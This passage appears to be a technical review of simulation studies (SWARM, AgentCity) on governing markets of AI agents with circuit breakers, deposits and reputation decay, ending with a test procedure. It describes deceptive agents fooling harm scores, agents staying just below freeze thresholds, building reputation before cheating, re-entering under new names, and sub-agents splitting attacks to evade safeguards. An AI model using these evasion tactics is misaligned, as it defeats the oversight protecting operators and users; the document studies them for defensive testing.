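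The simulator also measures toxicity with the same kind of score that trips the breaker, so it can't detect harm that the score misses. A deceptive agent that makes no progress but has no rework or rejections and keeps its partner fully engaged would get a harm score of 0.23, which is lower than the honest average. Freezing honest agents and keeping deceptive ones like this would then lower measured toxicity. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the score against human judgements. Their appendix also gives adversarial agents an average harm score of 0.90, which is above the maximum their formula allows, so the code or the description must differ from the formula.

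Average toxicity can look good even after a market has stopped working, because it covers only accepted interactions. In the red-team scenario, where half the agents were adversarial, trade stopped after an early period of exploitation, but toxicity was 0.308, close to the baseline. The SWARM software page also reports, from 11 scenarios, that markets collapsed once adversarial agents made up between 37.5% and 50% of the population. Adjusting the levers delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

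### Decay, staking and the threshold dancers

In the decay sweep, the best result on both measures came from having no decay.

| Decay factor λ | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.303 | 108 |
| 0.80 | 0.302 | 108 |
| 0.90 | 0.299 | 110 |
| 0.95 | 0.295 | 114 |
| 1.00 (no decay) | 0.292 | 118 |

This is weak evidence against decay. The difference in toxicity between a λ of 0.95 and no decay is 0.003, less than the spread between runs. Welfare falls partly because SWARM adds each agent's reputation, multiplied by 1.5 in the strict scenario, to its payoff. If reputations are mostly positive, decay reduces welfare even when every agent behaves as before. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that decay demotivates cooperative agents, but scripted agents can't lose motivation.

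The sweep also hardly tests the problem that decay is meant to solve, which is an agent that earns a good record and then turns bad. The software page describes deceptive agents this way, but in the paper's script they do worthless work from the start, and the strict scenario has only one of them.

Aiersilan and Savitt define staking and slashing but don't vary either in the sweeps they report. They also don't vary two levers at once, so their results can't show whether staking adds anything once a circuit breaker is in place.

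The threshold-dancer scenario had the highest welfare, 355, and a toxicity of 0.353, but it failed the study's success criteria in every run. Aiersilan and Savitt say the dancers stay just below a freeze limit of about 0.35, but their table lists the limit for this scenario as 0.80. If all eight agents took part equally and the other five scored like honest agents, the three dancers' average toxicity would have been about 0.51, which isn't close to either limit.

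This is harder to interpret because dancers are scripted to keep the probability of a beneficial interaction just above the threshold, while the breaker acts on the probability of harm. With a threshold of 0.80, a dancer following the script would have a harm score just under 0.20 and behave better than an honest agent. Agents can exploit a fixed limit, as the purchasing agent did with two off-list payments an hour, but this scenario doesn't measure how much damage they do.

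### Why the simulations say little about deterrence

Most SWARM agents can't change their conduct to avoid a penalty. In one sweep, Aiersilan and Savitt raised the share of harm that agents had to pay for from 0% to 100%. Welfare fell from 262 to −68, but toxicity stayed at 0.3150, because the agents kept doing the same things at a greater loss. Slashing would probably have the same effect on them, except that an agent might eventually run out of money to stake and have to leave.

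In the audit sweep, raising the chance of an audit from zero to 50% also had little effect, with toxicity staying between 0.298 and 0.300. Toxicity was just as low with no audits, which rules out Aiersilan and Savitt's suggestion that a low audit rate may already deter as much as audits can. Their other suggestion, that the penalties were too small, can't be tested on agents that ignore penalties.

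A companion experiment let the standard for accepting an interaction adjust over time and charged agents for all the harm they caused. Toxicity fell by 34% and welfare rose by 137% compared with a fixed standard. This result supports selection, since a better standard can keep out bad work without changing anyone's conduct. In another version, agents could learn to improve their work after a rejection, and welfare was higher than with non-adaptive agents at every level of the harm charge. That is closer to deterrence, but the penalty combined a rejection with a charge for harm. Neither experiment tested freezes, deposits or decay.

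Aiersilan and Savitt also connected SWARM to language models, mainly to check that the scoring still worked. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B made eight times as many proposals as scripted agents, with an average probability of benefit of 0.75. A breaker that trips after a fixed number of violations would freeze these agents much sooner, even if their work was just as good. In another test, Claude 3.5 models told to behave badly showed no statistically significant change in 19 comparisons. The models date from 2024, and the tests did not vary the three levers.

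### AgentCity's planned experiment

*AgentCity* describes a larger experiment with language-model agents. The researchers pre-registered it, which means that they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. In the main part, 200 agents share a pool of resources and produce goods for 200 rounds. About 60% have cooperative personas, 25% are self-interested and 15% are adversarial. Each of four set-ups gets ten runs:

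| Set-up | Rules | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Nothing |
| Emergent | Written in the agents' prompts | Monitoring and graduated sanctions, without enforcement by contracts |
| Structural | Enforced by smart contracts | Rules that agents vote on |
| Full | Enforced by smart contracts | Economic incentives and simulated human judges |

At round 100, the researchers inject 15 adversarial agents, five of which vote as a bloc. They also remove 20 agents with high reputations and declare a finished piece of work defective.

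The April 2026 version of *AgentCity* contains no results, because the experiment was still running. The researchers had completed only five-agent pilots to check that the design was feasible.

The researchers' deterrence hypothesis is that sanctions will begin early and then decline as owners correct their agents. But sanctions would also decline if offenders were frozen out or learned to avoid detection, so the count of violations has to include those the monitors missed.

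Even complete results wouldn't show whether deposits or reputation caused an improvement, because the full set-up introduces all the economic incentives together. With ten runs per set-up, the experiment can reliably detect only very large effects, of at least 1.5 standard deviations. The researchers also registered the experiment before choosing the main language model, which leaves an important decision open.

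Other experiments with language models test related questions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues combined fines with suspensions but did not include deposits or reputation decay. Dante's *Behavior in Silico* uses language-model agents to recreate a 1992 experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner on sharing a common resource, then varies the governance mechanisms, models and prompts. According to *AgentCity*, an earlier paper by Dante on the same experiment found that agents shared the resource with full efficiency when they could make agreements and punish breaches, but failed when they could only talk. That is a reason to expect sanctions to influence such agents, but it doesn't show which of the three levers to use.

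### A procedure for testing a combined scheme

A designer can test a scheme in four stages, keeping the agent mix, payoffs and random seeds fixed so that only the levers change.

| Stage | What to run | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No levers | Violations per 1,000 opportunities, losses inside and outside the market, honest work completed, and the spread between runs |
| One lever at a time | Each lever at several settings | The same measures, plus violations by agents that are free to act, false findings, and their full cost to honest Operators |
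| Combinations | Every combination of the three levers | The same measures, plus how often one event triggers several penalties, and which Operators leave |
| Adaptive opponents | The best combinations against agents that learn the rules | The highest profit any opponent makes, how it made that profit, and the harm it caused |

In a simulation, the designer knows which agents are cheating, and should record the actual harm separately from the score that trips the breaker. Otherwise a deceptive agent could fool both the breaker and the test.

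The second stage should also separate deterrence from containment. For each lever, the designer can run one version that announces the penalty and carries it out, one that only announces it, and one that carries it out without warning. If the announcement alone reduces violations, the threat has changed conduct. If violations fall only when the system freezes agents, the freeze is containing them. An unenforced threat may wear off once agents notice that nothing happens, so violations in the early rounds are the most informative. Agents should receive the same advice about good conduct in every version.

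At the third stage, suppose there are 50 violations per 1,000 orders without any levers, 20 with a breaker, 40 with a deposit and 18 with both. If the effects added up, both together would leave 10. The deposit prevents 10 violations on its own but only 2 when a breaker is already in place, and it costs honest Operators just as much to fund. A designer might then drop the deposit, or keep it only to compensate victims.

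Small differences like these take many runs to detect. In SWARM's strict scenario, the standard deviation of toxicity between runs was about 0.01. Detecting a difference of 0.005 reliably would take roughly 80 runs per combination, or 640 for all eight. This is practical with scripted agents, since Aiersilan and Savitt ran their main experiments on a laptop. With language models, it would be cheaper to test only five versions: no levers, all three, and each of the three pairs, to show what each lever adds to the other two.

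Opponents at the fourth stage should be able to learn. A program could play the same Operator hundreds of times, receive the record of each attempt, and search for more profitable ways to cheat. It should be able to stay just below the freeze threshold, build up a reputation before stealing, withdraw its deposit early, return under a new name, and trigger false freezes against competitors. The program's highest profit matters more than its average, because other Operators can copy a successful method.

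Some opponents in the test should work together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that individually safe agents often don't make a safe system. His examples include the OpenAI agents that coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, and hackers who split a campaign among sub-agents to get past safeguards.

The designer should write down the measures and the standard for success before running the test. Qian (2026) did this for an experiment on small economies of Claude Opus 4.8 agents in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, so it is feasible with recent models. For a hospital market, the standard might be that harm falls by at least half, honest Operators lose no more than 2% of their income to false findings, and no opponent profits by cheating.

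If the designer tuned the thresholds and reported results against the same set of opponents, the scheme would look safer than it is. The designer should therefore set aside some opponents and seeds for a final test, and repeat that test when Operators switch to new models.
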